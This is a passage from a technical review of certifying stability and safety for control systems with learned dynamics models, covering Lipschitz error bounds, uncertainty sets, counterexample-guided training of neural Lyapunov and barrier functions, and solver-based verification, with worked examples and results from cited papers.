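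The amount of data needed for a good estimate depends on where f is steepest. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which f reaches its steepest slope at a single point and in a single direction. Two samples must then lie close to that point, on opposite sides of it and nearly in line with that direction. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/t^(2d−1), where t is how far the estimate may fall short and d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, halving t takes about 32 times as many samples.

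### Bounding the slope of the error directly

Where the model is good, f and f̂ rise and fall together, so their difference changes slowly. Adding K and K̂ ignores this. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the Lipschitz constant of the residual itself, Kₑ, and obtain the bound

‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ Kₑr + e

Kₑ never exceeds K + K̂ and can be much smaller. But it depends on the unknown f, so it has to be estimated from data.

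The method tries to extrapolate beyond the steepest slope observed. It draws many batches of random pairs of samples and records the steepest slope of the residual in each batch. If the slopes have an upper limit, extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that these batch maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which ends at that limit. The method fits this distribution to the maxima, checks the fit with a standard test, and sets Kₑ to the estimated end point plus a safety margin.

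They set the allowance so that each estimate is high enough with a probability of 97.5%. Their planner needs estimates of three constants, and the probability that all three estimates are high enough is about 93%. If they are, the guarantee holds for every run.

The 97.5% is approximate because, as Knuth and colleagues note, the theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. Passing the test also does not prove that the records follow the assumed curve. If no pair of samples has landed on a narrow ramp, the data will not show it, and the fitted curve will end too early.

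They applied the method to a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six inputs, using 9 million training samples and another million to estimate Kₑ. In twelve dimensions, 9 million samples leave gaps of at least 0.3 somewhere in the sampled box. But Kₑ was only about 0.22, so the error bound was 0.134 per time step of 0.1 seconds. This is still loose, since the quadrotor's state can move by only about 0.25 in one step. In flight, the quadrotor deviated from its planned path by at most about 0.01. The bound was much tighter on a simpler system with two state variables, where it was 0.215 and the largest deviation was 0.199.

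Knuth and colleagues also choose the region to suit the data. They discard samples where the model fits badly, draw a ball around each remaining sample, and restrict the planner to the union of these balls. A planner without this restriction sent the quadrotor into places where the model was wrong, and the quadrotor strayed by as much as 153. A certificate can use the same idea if one of its level sets fits inside the trusted region.

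### Noisy measurements

All these calculations assume exact data. If each measured value of f may be off by up to ν, the true error at a sample can exceed the measured error by up to ν, and ε grows by ν. Adding samples does not remove this increase. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise, but the bound then holds only with some probability.

In continuous time the noise is usually larger, because sensors measure the state and engineers have to calculate its rate of change. Suppose that each reading of the pendulum's speed may be off by n, and that readings are Δt apart. The calculated acceleration may then be off by

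2n/Δt + BΔt/2

where B bounds how fast the acceleration itself changes. With n = 0.0001 radians per second and Δt = 0.01 seconds, the first term alone is 0.02, about half of the total error that the pendulum's certificate permits. A shorter interval increases the first term and a longer one increases the second. Even the best interval leaves an error of 2√(nB).

Noise also distorts estimates of K. Two samples a distance d apart can show a slope as large as 2ν/d even if f is constant, and a small covering radius requires samples that are close together. For ν = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, the false slope can be as large as 20. The method of Knuth and colleagues fails if two measurements at the same state and input disagree, since the slope between them is infinite.

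If the noise has a known bound, engineers can subtract its largest possible effect before calculating each slope. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) does this for noise in both inputs and outputs. With about 6,900 random samples, its method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand further comparisons would exceed the estimate. This is weaker than an upper bound on K, because the few exceptions may be very steep. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) derives the minimum number of samples needed with and without noise, and proposes a faster estimator that converges to the true constant under many kinds of noise.

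### Three grounds for a guarantee

Samari and colleagues classify data-driven guarantees by what justifies generalizing from measured states to unmeasured ones. The justification can be statistical, or it can rest on Lipschitz continuity or known structure.

A statistical guarantee requires independent random samples but no knowledge of K. Suppose engineers fix ε in advance and then find no larger error in 10,000 fresh samples. With 99.9% confidence, the error exceeds ε on less than 0.07% of the region, measured by the probability of drawing a sample there. In the pendulum's disc of radius 4, a smaller disc of radius 0.1 covers about that share of the area. The guarantee does not rule out that many trajectories pass through such a disc, or that the error inside it is very large.

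Two other common tools give probabilistic bounds. Gaussian-process regression returns a band around its prediction that contains f with a chosen probability, if its assumptions about the noise and the smoothness of f are right. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out samples to bound the next error with a chosen probability, but this probability is an average over states drawn the same way as the held-out samples and does not apply at each state.

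A guarantee from Lipschitz continuity, such as the covering bound, holds with certainty at every state if K is correct and the samples lie on a grid. If the samples are random, the only uncertainty left is whether they cover the region. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Samari and colleagues add that both statistical and Lipschitz guarantees are hard to obtain in practice, because independent samples require many separate runs and a grid requires starting the system at every grid point. They therefore consider both approaches suitable mainly for simulators. But engineers with a simulator often have its equations too, and can then bound the model's error directly, as Mathiesen and colleagues do.

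Known structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In a monotone system, a larger starting state always leads to a larger next state, so if a state lies between two samples in every coordinate, its successor lies between theirs. This bound requires no Lipschitz constant. Knowing which functions appear in the equation, as Hu and colleagues assume, can reduce the number even further. Three exact and suitably varied measurements are then enough to determine the equation for the pendulum's acceleration, whereas the covering bound needed 4 × 10¹⁵ samples. If the real pendulum also has dry friction, which is not among those functions, the fitted equation is wrong and the residual is not zero. Further measurements would probably reveal the mismatch, but bounding the residual would again require one of the other two kinds of guarantee.

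## Conditions that hold for every model in an uncertainty set

A bound on the residual restricts the real dynamics to a set containing f̂ plus each residual that the bound allows. If one function V decreases under every member of this uncertainty set, it decreases for the real system too. The constant margin Lε is the crudest way to ensure this, since it allows for errors in every direction and assumes the steepest slope of V everywhere. Engineers often know more about the error than just its size, and they can certify a larger region if the set reflects what they know.

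### The worst-case term

Fix a state and write d for the residual there. V decreases for every member of the set if ∇V · f̂ plus the largest possible value of ∇V · d is negative. That largest value depends on the shape of the set:

ball, ‖d‖ ≤ ε: ‖∇V‖ε

box, |dᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each component: the sum of |∂V/∂xᵢ|εᵢ

ellipsoid, d = Gw with ‖w‖ ≤ 1: ‖Gᵀ∇V‖

hull of the models f₁, …, fₖ: the largest of ∇V · (fᵢ − f̂)

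The worst residual in the box has every component at its limit, with the same sign as the slope of V along that coordinate. The sum gives this residual's contribution to the derivative of V directly, so the verifier need not try all 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional box. For a barrier function h, the same term, with h in place of V, is subtracted from ∇h · f̂.

Suppose ∇V = (3, 0.1) and the model's error is at most 0.01 in the first component and 1 in the second. A pendulum model can have errors like these if its angle equation is almost exact and its acceleration is poorly known. The penalty for the box is 3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. The smallest ball that contains the box has a radius of just over 1 and a penalty of about 3.0, which is 23 times as large. Almost all of the difference arises because the ball allows errors of up to 1 in the first component, where the known bound is 0.01. The smallest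 ellipsoid around the box has a penalty of 0.15.

### Why the corners of a hull are enough

The hull of several models contains all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In continuous time, the verifier only has to check the original models. At a fixed state ∇V is a fixed vector, so

∇V · (w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ) = w₁(∇V · f₁) + … + wₖ(∇V · fₖ)

If V decreases under each of the k models, the right side is negative. This holds for a V of any shape, and the weights may vary with the state and over time.

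When the input has not yet been chosen, the same input must work at every corner. The systems ẋ = u and ẋ = −u can each be stabilised separately, but no input works for both. Their hull contains ẋ = 0, where the input has no effect, a case covered in the section on filters.

In discrete time, averaging the models averages their next states, and V can be higher at that average than at any of the corner models' next states. Take V = x² + sin²(πx), the earlier example with a second minimum. At x = 1.05, V is 1.13. If two models predict next states of 0 and 1, V falls to 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Their average predicts 0.5, where V is 1.25, so V rises. This can't happen if V is convex, because V at an average of states is then at most the average of V at those states. Convex level sets are enough. For other functions, the verifier has to search the whole set of possible next states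 or bound V there with its Lipschitz constant.

### One certificate for several scenarios

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, built a training method on the corner argument. Engineers list scenarios, such as the lightest and heaviest payload, and a single network V must decrease in all of them under the same input. V must also be at most c on safe states and above c on unsafe ones, so it proves both stability and safety. The argument requires dynamics affine in the uncertain parameters. Mass usually enters as 1/m, so the method uses 1/m as the parameter. While the system runs, a quadratic program with one constraint per scenario chooses the input.

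On seven simulated tasks, this controller was compared with robust model predictive control, which plans ahead for the worst disturbance and here used linearised models. A Segway that had to duck under an obstacle stayed safe in every run with the learned certificate and in 21% of runs with the better of two planner settings. The controller solved its quadratic program in at most 19 milliseconds per step, while the planner took at least 170. The planner was more accurate on one car-tracking task, with a largest error of 0.16 compared with the controller's 1.03, but only because the simulation waited for it to finish each calculation.

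One task involved learned dynamics. A drone had to hover near the ground, and a network predicted the ground's aerodynamic effect on it. All runs were safe, and the drone ended 0.13 from its goal on average, compared with 0.21 for the planner. However, the scenarios varied only the drone's mass and included no network error, so even a full proof would have relied on the learned part of the model being exact.

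Dawson and colleagues report that they did not exhaustively verify the certificates for any of the tasks, and they found small violations at scattered states. They also observed that a shared certificate can leave a permanent error near the goal. No single input holds the car exactly on a path of unknown curvature, so a shared certificate can guarantee only that the car comes close to the path.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

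A constant error bound ε must be at least as large as the largest model error anywhere in the region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead uses a known function ε(x) and a matrix G that specifies the directions in which the error can act. The penalty becomes ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ε(x), and V must decrease everywhere outside a small ball.

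An error bound that varies with the state can give a much stronger guarantee than a constant one. Let f̂(x) = −x and V(x) = x² on |x| ≤ 1, and suppose the error bound is 0.02 for |x| ≤ 0.5 and then rises linearly to 0.6 at |x| = 1. The varying bound proves that the real system approaches |x| ≤ 0.02, while the constant bound 0.6 proves only that it approaches |x| ≤ 0.6. The pointwise form of the covering bound provides a state-dependent bound of this kind.

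Wei and colleagues stress that the resulting guarantee is certain if the error bound is certain, and holds with high probability if the bound does. They leave finding the bound to others.

The spread of predictions across an ensemble, meaning several networks trained from different initial weights, can be smaller than the true model error, so using it as ε(x) does not guarantee a valid bound. Even if the networks' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five networks would all err on the same side at a given state with probability 2/32, or about 6%, and the true value would then lie outside their range. In practice the errors are not independent, because the networks are trained on the same data. If no sample shows a sharp change in f, all five may predict nearly the same smooth curve there.

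Disagreement is still useful for deciding where to collect data, but engineers need one of the three grounds from the previous section to justify a bound. *Neural Barriers*, for example, uses conformal prediction to quantify the uncertainty of its learned model during operation. Its safety guarantee holds with a stated probability and assumes that the system is Lipschitz continuous.

### Sets of probability distributions

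Sometimes engineers have a few samples of the error but no limit on its size. For this case, Long, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty*, write the dynamics as f̂(x) + D(x)ξ, where D(x) is a known matrix and ξ is a vector of random coefficients with an unknown distribution. They consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the samples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. At each state, V must decrease with probability at least 1 − β under each distribution they consider.

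If β is at most one divided by the number of samples, a simpler condition is sufficient. Divided by β and without its small extra margin, it reads

(largest ∇V · (f̂ + Dξᵢ) over the samples) + (r/β)(largest |∇V · dⱼ| over the columns of D) ≤ 0

The first term is the corner condition for the hull of the sampled models. The second is the worst case over coefficients whose differences from a sample, summed over all components, are at most r/β. The method therefore amounts to using an ordinary uncertainty set around the samples. With the paper's values, r = 0.25 and β = 0.1, the set extends 2.5 beyond each sample.

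The method was tested on a polynomial system with two state variables, using nine samples of ξ for training and 5,000 new coefficient vectors from shifted distributions for evaluation. In one test with normally distributed coefficients, a neural V trained without uncertainty failed for 16.7% of the draws. Training on the nine samples alone reduced this to 6.2%, and adding the Wasserstein term reduced it to 3.2%. In a harder case, the corresponding failure rates were 100%, 1.3% and 0.7%.

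For polynomial certificates, Long and colleagues prove a probabilistic guarantee of decrease if r is large enough for the number of samples and extreme coefficients are rare enough. The guarantee applies to each state separately, so a 90% chance of decrease at every state does not mean that 90% of trajectories converge. The neural version has no such proof because training enforces the condition only at sampled states.

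### How much error a discrete-time certificate tolerates

In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) measure how large an uncertainty set a trained certificate can withstand. Their set contains every next state whose components each differ from the predicted values by at most δ. V must fall by at least a fixed amount a per step until the system reaches its goal. By the earlier discrete-time bound, the certificate can withstand any δ below a/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V in the ∞-norm.

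The experiments tested three ways to increase the tolerance. The first limits L during training, the second adds Lδ to the required decrease in V, and the third searches around each predicted next state for the point where V is highest and trains on that point. A verifier then finds the largest δ for which the conditions hold. The equations of both test systems, a pendulum and a docking spacecraft, were known.

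For the pendulum, limiting L raised the certified δ from 0.0015 to 0.0084. With steps of 0.05 seconds, 0.0084 corresponds to an error of about 0.17 in the rate of change of the angle or speed. The new δ is 5.6 times the old one, but the abstract reports "up to 4.6 times", apparently from the 460% increase. The baseline of 0.0015 was also unusually poor. Over five runs, the baseline averaged 0.0042 and the best method 0.0081. That is a 1.9-fold improvement, the same as the average for the spacecraft, so a doubling is a fairer summary.

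The verifier is worth using even when L is known, because it can certify a larger tolerance than the formula a/L gives. In the pendulum experiment, a was 0.005 and the limit on L was 3, which becomes about 4.2 when distance is measured by the largest component. The formula then gives a tolerance of 0.0012, a seventh of what the verifier certified by examining V directly.

Simulations with random errors are a poor substitute for conditions that hold for every model in the set. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the baseline controller brought the pendulum to its goal in every run with random errors of up to 0.05 at each step, but in only 39% of runs when the errors were at most 0.01 and chosen at each step to raise V.

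### Barriers that transfer between maps

An uncertainty set can also represent information that the certificate does not use. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train a barrier on a vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle, then apply it to every obstacle on a new map without retraining. Their theorem covers static spherical obstacles of different sizes and positions, for one vehicle with known dynamics. It does not cover transfer between vehicles, and each of their three simulated vehicles has its own barrier.

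The relative coordinates may omit information that affects how they change. The theorem treats this information as a residual and requires the barrier condition to hold for each of its possible values. The controller sees the full state, so it can choose a different input for each value. When the model error is unknown, the controller must choose one input that works for every possible error, which is harder.

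One test compared barriers with and without the direction from the obstacle to a planar aircraft. Direction matters because an aircraft approaching from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. The barrier without direction let the aircraft collide from 16 of 65 starts below an obstacle where braking alone could have prevented a collision, compared with 5 for the barrier that included it.

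The theorem requires the barrier condition to hold throughout a region of relative coordinates, but the checks were statistical. The verifier proved the condition on 99.62% of randomly placed small boxes for a simple point mass and on 97.20% for the planar aircraft. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, only individual states were tested. The quadrotor had no collisions in 576 runs from rest, half of them on maps not used during development. This result relied on an additional check of each input before use, which has no proof of its own. Without that check, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision.

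### What a larger set costs

The region a certificate can cover shrinks as the uncertainty set grows. Suppose the learned model is ẋ = f̂(x) = −x + x³, whose trajectories converge to the origin from |x| < 1, and the magnitude of its error is at most ε. With V = x², the state moves toward the origin even under the worst-case error wherever |x| − |x|³ > ε.

| Error bound ε | Certified starting states | States the system approaches |
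|---|---|---|
| 0 | within 1 | the origin |
| 0.1 | within 0.946 | within 0.101 |
| 0.3 | within 0.786 | within 0.339 |
| 0.38 | within 0.630 | within 0.523 |
| 0.4 | none | none |

The left side never exceeds 0.385, so no state satisfies the condition if the error bound is larger than that. Choosing a different V would not help, because with a constant error of 0.4, the real system moves to the right from every starting state between −1 and 1 and never comes back.

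When training returns a small certified region or none at all, the uncertainty set may be too large or the training may have been poor. To check whether the set is too large, engineers can simulate f̂ plus an allowed error, such as one that always points along ∇V, and look for a trajectory that leaves the intended region. If they find one, no certificate can cover its starting state with that controller, so they need a smaller error bound or a different controller.

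The simulated error has to be allowed to vary. Consider

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + ax₂

dx₂/dt = −bx₁ − 0.1x₂

where (a, b) lies on the line between (1, 10) and (10, 1). For every fixed pair, the state spirals into the origin. But if the system switches between the two end points each time it crosses an axis, in the right order, the state grows about ninefold every half turn. No single V can therefore decrease under both. If a and b are in fact constant, this failure comes only from the way the set is defined, and a V that also depends on them can prove stability.

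If no allowed error causes a failure, poor training becomes the likelier explanation, though the search may have missed something. A useful test is to set ε to zero and train again. If the region stays much smaller than the one seen in simulation, model error is not the main cause. Published comparisons show how much the method matters:

- On a simulated quadrotor, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, certified a region 164 times larger than the previous best method had.
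- Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, report regions up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on linear matrix inequalities.
- Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, enlarged the region by requiring V to fall only on average over several steps.

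For the docking spacecraft, Wang and colleagues obtained a certificate in three rounds of training with a limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant. With a limit of 0.8, training had not converged after 12 hours. This doesn't prove that no such certificate exists for that network and controller, because the search may have needed more time.

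## Training the certificate with counterexamples

A margin or an uncertainty set makes the inequalities stricter, but engineers still have to find a function that satisfies them. The standard method alternates between a learner, which adjusts the weights of V, and a verifier, which searches for states where V fails. Papers call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. With a learned model f̂ and an error bound ε, the steps are:

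1. Draw states from the region, leaving out the excluded ball.
2. Adjust V, and the controller if it is trained too, to reduce the violations at these states.
3. Ask the verifier for any state in the region where an inequality fails.
4. If there is one, add it to the training states and go back to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop.

### The training loss

For a Lyapunov function in continuous time, the violation at a state is

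v(x) = max(0, ∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖ε + τ)

The term ‖∇V‖ε is the margin for model error. The small constant τ makes V decrease by a little more than necessary at each training state, so that it also decreases nearby. The full loss is

a · (average of v(x) over training states with V(x) ≤ c)

\+ b · (average of max(0, V(x)/c − 1) over states that should be certified)

\+ w · (size of the network's weights)

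The term with a penalises violations inside the level set V ≤ c. The learner can remove a violation at x by making V decrease there, or by raising V(x) above c, which takes x out of the certified set. If b were zero, the learner could reach zero loss by shrinking the level set until it contained almost nothing. The term with b prevents this by penalising states that should be in the set but lie outside it. If b is too large, the set extends to states from which the system cannot recover, and the violations there never disappear. The term with w favours smaller network weights and so usually a smoother V, which needs less margin.

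Long and colleagues use a discrete-time loss of this form in their 2025 work on certificates that decrease only on average over several steps. For the term with b, they take random states near the edge of the domain, or search there for states with low V. The certified area for a pendulum was 42.9 when V had to fall at every step, 76.7 when they averaged over two steps and 89.6 over three. For a quadrotor it grew only from 103.3 to 113.5. They knew the dynamics, but with a learned model each extra step would add prediction error and require a larger margin, which would cancel some of the gain.

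The balance between a and b varies. Mittal and colleagues weight violations 1,000 times as heavily as their region term. As printed, that term has the wrong sign, and minimising it would push states where V decreases out of the set. The effect of τ also depends on the scale of V. Pauli and Barreau avoid this dependence by dividing the violation by the length of the gradient. They start training from the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearised system, which is already valid near the equilibrium.

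A barrier function needs a penalty for each of its three conditions. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) penalises h + δ wherever it is positive at an unsafe state, for a small δ > 0. It can also penalise negative h at a chosen list of starting states, to keep those states in the safe set. If the loss is still nonzero at any sampled state after a fixed number of passes, the program restarts from new weights.

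### A cheap search before the costly one

Proving that no violation exists takes much more computation than finding one, so most programs begin with a gradient-based attack. The attack starts from a random state, takes a short step in the direction that increases the violation fastest, returns to the region if it has left, and repeats. Each step requires only a few evaluations of the networks, and many attacks can run in parallel.

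Evaluating the inequality at the state an attack finds is enough to confirm a violation. An attack that finds no violation does not prove that none exist, because one may lie in a small region that none of the starting points led to. The full verifier is then necessary. Long and colleagues use attacks throughout training and run the verifier only at the end.

Many gradient searches for counterexamples may end at the same state, which makes most of them redundant. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, add random noise to the gradient steps so that the searches spread over several counterexamples. They also start each round of searches from the states found in the previous round, because a small change to the weights moves the worst states only slightly.

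### Why the loop may not end

With a general network, the loop can run forever. Repairing V at one state changes it at others, so new violations may keep appearing. Training can also get stuck before it has repaired the ones already found.

The search can find only finitely many new counterexamples if the region is fixed and bounded, training reaches zero loss in every round, and the Lipschitz constant of ∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖ε never exceeds M. This expression is at most −τ at every training state and at least zero at a new counterexample, so each new counterexample is at least τ/M from every training state. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points this far apart. In a square with sides of length 2, with τ = 0.1 and M = 10, there can be at most about 51,000. In the corresponding six-dimensional box, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁴, which is too large to be useful in practice. Gradient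 descent also does not guarantee the zero loss assumed here.

A stronger guarantee is available if V is linear in its parameters. Take the stable system from an earlier section,

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

with V = x₁² + px₂², where p is a number between 0 and 5. The learner first tries the midpoint, p = 2.5. At the state (1, 1), V changes at a rate of 6 − 2p = 1, so it rises. This counterexample rules out every p up to 3. The next midpoint is 4. At (2, 1) the rate is 8 − 2p = 0, which rules out every p up to 4. The third guess, 4.5, is valid, because the rate is −2(x₁ − 2x₂)² − 2(p − 4)x₂². Each counterexample removes at least half of the remaining values, including some that the learner has not tried.

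*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab et al., 2020) applies this idea to V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. At a fixed state, the change in V is linear in P, so each counterexample gives a plane that cuts the set of candidate matrices, and the learner discards one side. The learner always proposes the analytic centre of the remaining set, which lies deep inside it, so every cut removes a substantial part. If the valid matrices include a ball of radius r, the loop ends after at most on the order of n³/r² rounds, where n is the number of state variables. If no valid matrix exists, the number of rounds has no such bound, but the loop proves that none exists if the remaining set becomes empty.

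Chen and colleagues tested the loop on a system with two state variables and a neural controller with three layers of ten ReLU units. The loop found a quadratic V in 10 rounds and 9.8 seconds, but only after they scaled the target region down to 89% of its original width. When they used a V that is quadratic in both the current and the next state, the loop found one that covered the full region in 5 rounds and 51.4 seconds.

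Chen and colleagues worked with known piecewise linear dynamics. A learned ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the same method can in principle handle it. The argument still holds with model error, because (f̂ + d)ᵀP(f̂ + d) is linear in P for a fixed state x and a fixed residual d. However, the verifier must search over d as well as x.

Another way to end the loop is to design the loss so that reaching zero proves the certificate valid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute the loss over whole sets of states, so no separate verifier is needed. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gets the same guarantee with monotone networks and constraints derived from data. With either method, training can still fail to reach zero loss.

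A language model can also act as the learner. In *BarrierBench* (2025), Taheri, Taban and colleagues had language models propose barrier functions as formulas, then gave them counterexamples from SMT solvers to guide the next proposal. On 100 systems with known equations, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 this way, compared with 41 from a single prompt. ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17. The full method also supplied solved examples and allowed up to 25 attempts per system. With these examples, Claude solved 49 systems on its first attempt, so most of its gain came from repeated, checked attempts. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better.

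### Training V on a fixed model

So far f̂ has stayed fixed while V changes, which makes testing easier. According to *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, training the model first also keeps its training objective from competing with the barrier's.

Mittal and colleagues also fix the model and alternate between updating V and the controller. Their controller picks the input that minimises an immediate cost plus a multiple of V at the predicted next state. The program first trains V on 10,000 transitions recorded under an existing controller. It then tries several multiples of V, keeps the best, and simulates new transitions with f̂ to train the next V. It compares the multiples on a level set slightly larger than the current one, which brings in possible counterexamples from just outside. It counts the validation states at which V decreases instead of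 using a verifier.

On a simulated car with the exact model, the share of validation states at which V decreased rose from 92.2% to 94.9% over three rounds. With the learned model it was 91.7%, then 92.3%, then 91.6%, so Mittal and colleagues kept the second round. On the true dynamics, the resulting controller brought the car to its goal in 86.0% of runs, compared with 81.3% for the five-step planner that had supplied the recordings. It both reached the goal and respected the constraints in 72.7% of runs, compared with 73.3% for the planner. The method works for training a controller, but V still failed to decrease at 7.7% of validation states, so V is not a certificate. Mittal and colleagues recommend formal verification for real applications.

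### Updating the model from new data

A fixed model cannot become more accurate where the certificate most depends on it, so Luo and Ma refit the model in every round. Their method, CRABS, starts with a controller that is safe but achieves little. In each round, it collects data, refits the model, trains a barrier h for the current controller, and then improves the controller subject to that barrier.

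Their barrier has the form

h(x) = 1 − softplus(q(x) − q(x₀)) − B(x)

where q is a network, x₀ is the starting state and softplus(y) = log(1 + eʸ). The fixed function B is above 1 at unsafe states and close to zero at typical safe ones. For any weights, h is therefore negative at unsafe states and about 0.31 at the start. Training only has to ensure that no step leads out of the set h ≥ 0. The model is an ensemble of networks, and h must stay non-negative at the next state that each of them predicts. An extra term penalises any state where h falls below its value from the previous round, so that the certified set tends to grow.

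During data collection, the program samples randomly varied inputs and applies one only if every next state predicted by the ensemble is safe according to the barrier. Otherwise it uses the certified controller. With more data, the ensemble's predictions agree over a larger region, so the certified set can grow and the program can explore more widely.

The tests used four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a cart and pole, three of which rewarded driving the system close to the safety limit. CRABS had no safety violations in any of its four runs per task. The other learning methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum. One of them earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks. A version of CRABS with a hand-made barrier also had many violations, so learning the barrier helped prevent them. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee. They check the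 barrier only by searching for counterexamples, and the spread of an ensemble's predictions can be smaller than their error.

### How a joint loss can bend the model

In CRABS, only the prediction error trains the model. Other methods add the certificate's violation to the model's own loss:

(prediction error) + λ · (violation of the decrease condition)

The optimiser can then reduce a violation by changing V or by changing f̂. In the two-variable system, suppose the model has learned the coefficient 4 correctly while V still has p = 1. At (1, 1), V rises at a rate of 4. The real system is stable and only V is wrong, but a gradient step on the violation lowers the model's coefficient by as much as it raises p. If V later becomes valid, the violation disappears and minimising the prediction error moves the coefficient back to 4.

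If no valid V exists, the distortion is permanent. For example, suppose the true system is ẋ = 0.05x, which slowly moves away from the origin. The model is f̂ = kx, the candidate certificate is V = x², and V must fall at a rate of at least 0.1V. With squared prediction error, the joint loss is smallest at k = 0.05 − λ for λ up to 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the model is f̂ = −0.05x and satisfies the certificate condition everywhere. Its mean squared error on |x| ≤ 1 is only 0.0033, which would be easy to overlook in a model with other, faster variables.

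Alternating updates do not prevent this if the model's update also penalises the violation, as in Jena and colleagues' method. In their tests this was mostly an advantage, because all five systems were in fact stable. The mean prediction error for a pendulum was 0.004, compared with 0.018 for a similar network trained without the penalty. For a heat-diffusion system with 100 state variables, the error was 0.060, compared with 6.354. On a group of small power grids the mean errors were equal, but the penalised model had the larger root-mean-square error.

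The most direct protection is a stop-gradient, which lets training use f̂ to compute the violation but not change f̂ to reduce it. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) trains a robot's controller on predicted trajectories this way. The barrier violation adjusts the part of the network that chooses inputs, and only prediction error adjusts the part that predicts motion. Both parts share a transformer, so the separation is complete only if the violation does not change the shared layers. Chauhan and Garg call the method model-free, but during training it uses the simulator's true dynamics to compute corrected inputs.

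Engineers who keep the joint loss can use held-out data to check whether the model is bent. A bent model predicts that V falls faster than it really does, so the average of ∇V · (f − f̂) over held-out measurements is clearly positive. In the example, ∇V · (f − f̂) is positive at every state except the origin, where it is zero.

They also have to derive ε again after every change to the model. In the example, the model could have fitted the data exactly before joint training, and a verifier that still used ε = 0 afterwards would accept the certificate.

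### Real and spurious counterexamples

A verifier that works with f̂ and ε returns states where V might rise for some system in the uncertainty set, but the real system may not be that one. To find out, engineers can bring the real system to the state x, apply the input π(x), and measure ẋ. If ∇V · ẋ is positive, the counterexample is real, and V or the controller has to change. If it is negative, the counterexample is spurious and comes from the model. When the measurement error can be as large as ν, the result is conclusive only if |∇V · ẋ| exceeds ‖∇V‖ν.

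For example, let V = x², and suppose that at x = 1 the model predicts a velocity of −0.3 with an error of up to 0.4. The verifier reports a violation because the upper bound on V's derivative, −0.6 + 0.8, is positive. The measured velocity is −0.5, so V actually falls at a rate of 1. The measurement replaces the error bound of 0.4 at this state with a known residual of −0.2, and refitting the model tightens the bound at nearby states. A learner that treated the counterexample as real would have changed V to suit dynamics that the system does not have, and probably lost part of the region.

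This makes the verifier a good guide to where to collect data, since a model error matters only where it could change the verification result. But counterexamples often lie near the edge of the safe set, where taking a measurement may be dangerous. This is not a problem in a simulator. On a real machine, engineers can follow Luo and Ma by collecting data inside the set certified so far, close to its boundary, and letting the set grow as the model improves.

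Querying counterexamples cannot reveal states that the verifier wrongly accepted. If the residual exceeds ε at an accepted state, V may rise there on the real system, and the loop will not measure it. Engineers should therefore compute ∇V · ẋ for all recorded data, including data from accepted states.

### Diagnosing a loop that fails

The pattern of violations often indicates their cause. For example, if the learned model has a slightly displaced equilibrium, as in f̂ = −x + 0.01, then V = x² rises along trajectories for every x between 0 and 0.01. Training V further on that model will not remove these violations.

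| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss oscillates and old violations return | The program discards earlier counterexamples, or V and the model keep adjusting to each other | Keep every counterexample; freeze the model and see whether the loss settles |
| The certified region shrinks every round | The region weight b is too small, or ε is too large | Raise b; train once with ε = 0 for comparison |
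| Violations cluster at the region's boundary | The controller cannot recover from there, or the data end there | Simulate from those states; measure the real system nearby |
| Violations cluster at the equilibrium | A constant margin cannot hold there, or the model's equilibrium is displaced | Enlarge the excluded ball or use a proportional error bound; check that f̂(0) = 0 |
| The verifier finds nothing, but V rises in measured data | A joint loss has bent the model, or ε belongs to an earlier model | Refit the model without the penalty; derive ε again |

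## Verification with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Two kinds of solver can serve as the verifier in the training loop. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution, and a mixed-integer solver optimises over linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Both are practical only for small networks, and a learned dynamics model adds another network to every check.

### The search for one violating state

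Engineers negate the claim they want to prove: the conditions hold everywhere exactly when the search for a single violating state has no solution. For a learned model f̂, a region D, a margin β and an excluded ball of radius r₀, Zhou and colleagues search for a state x such that

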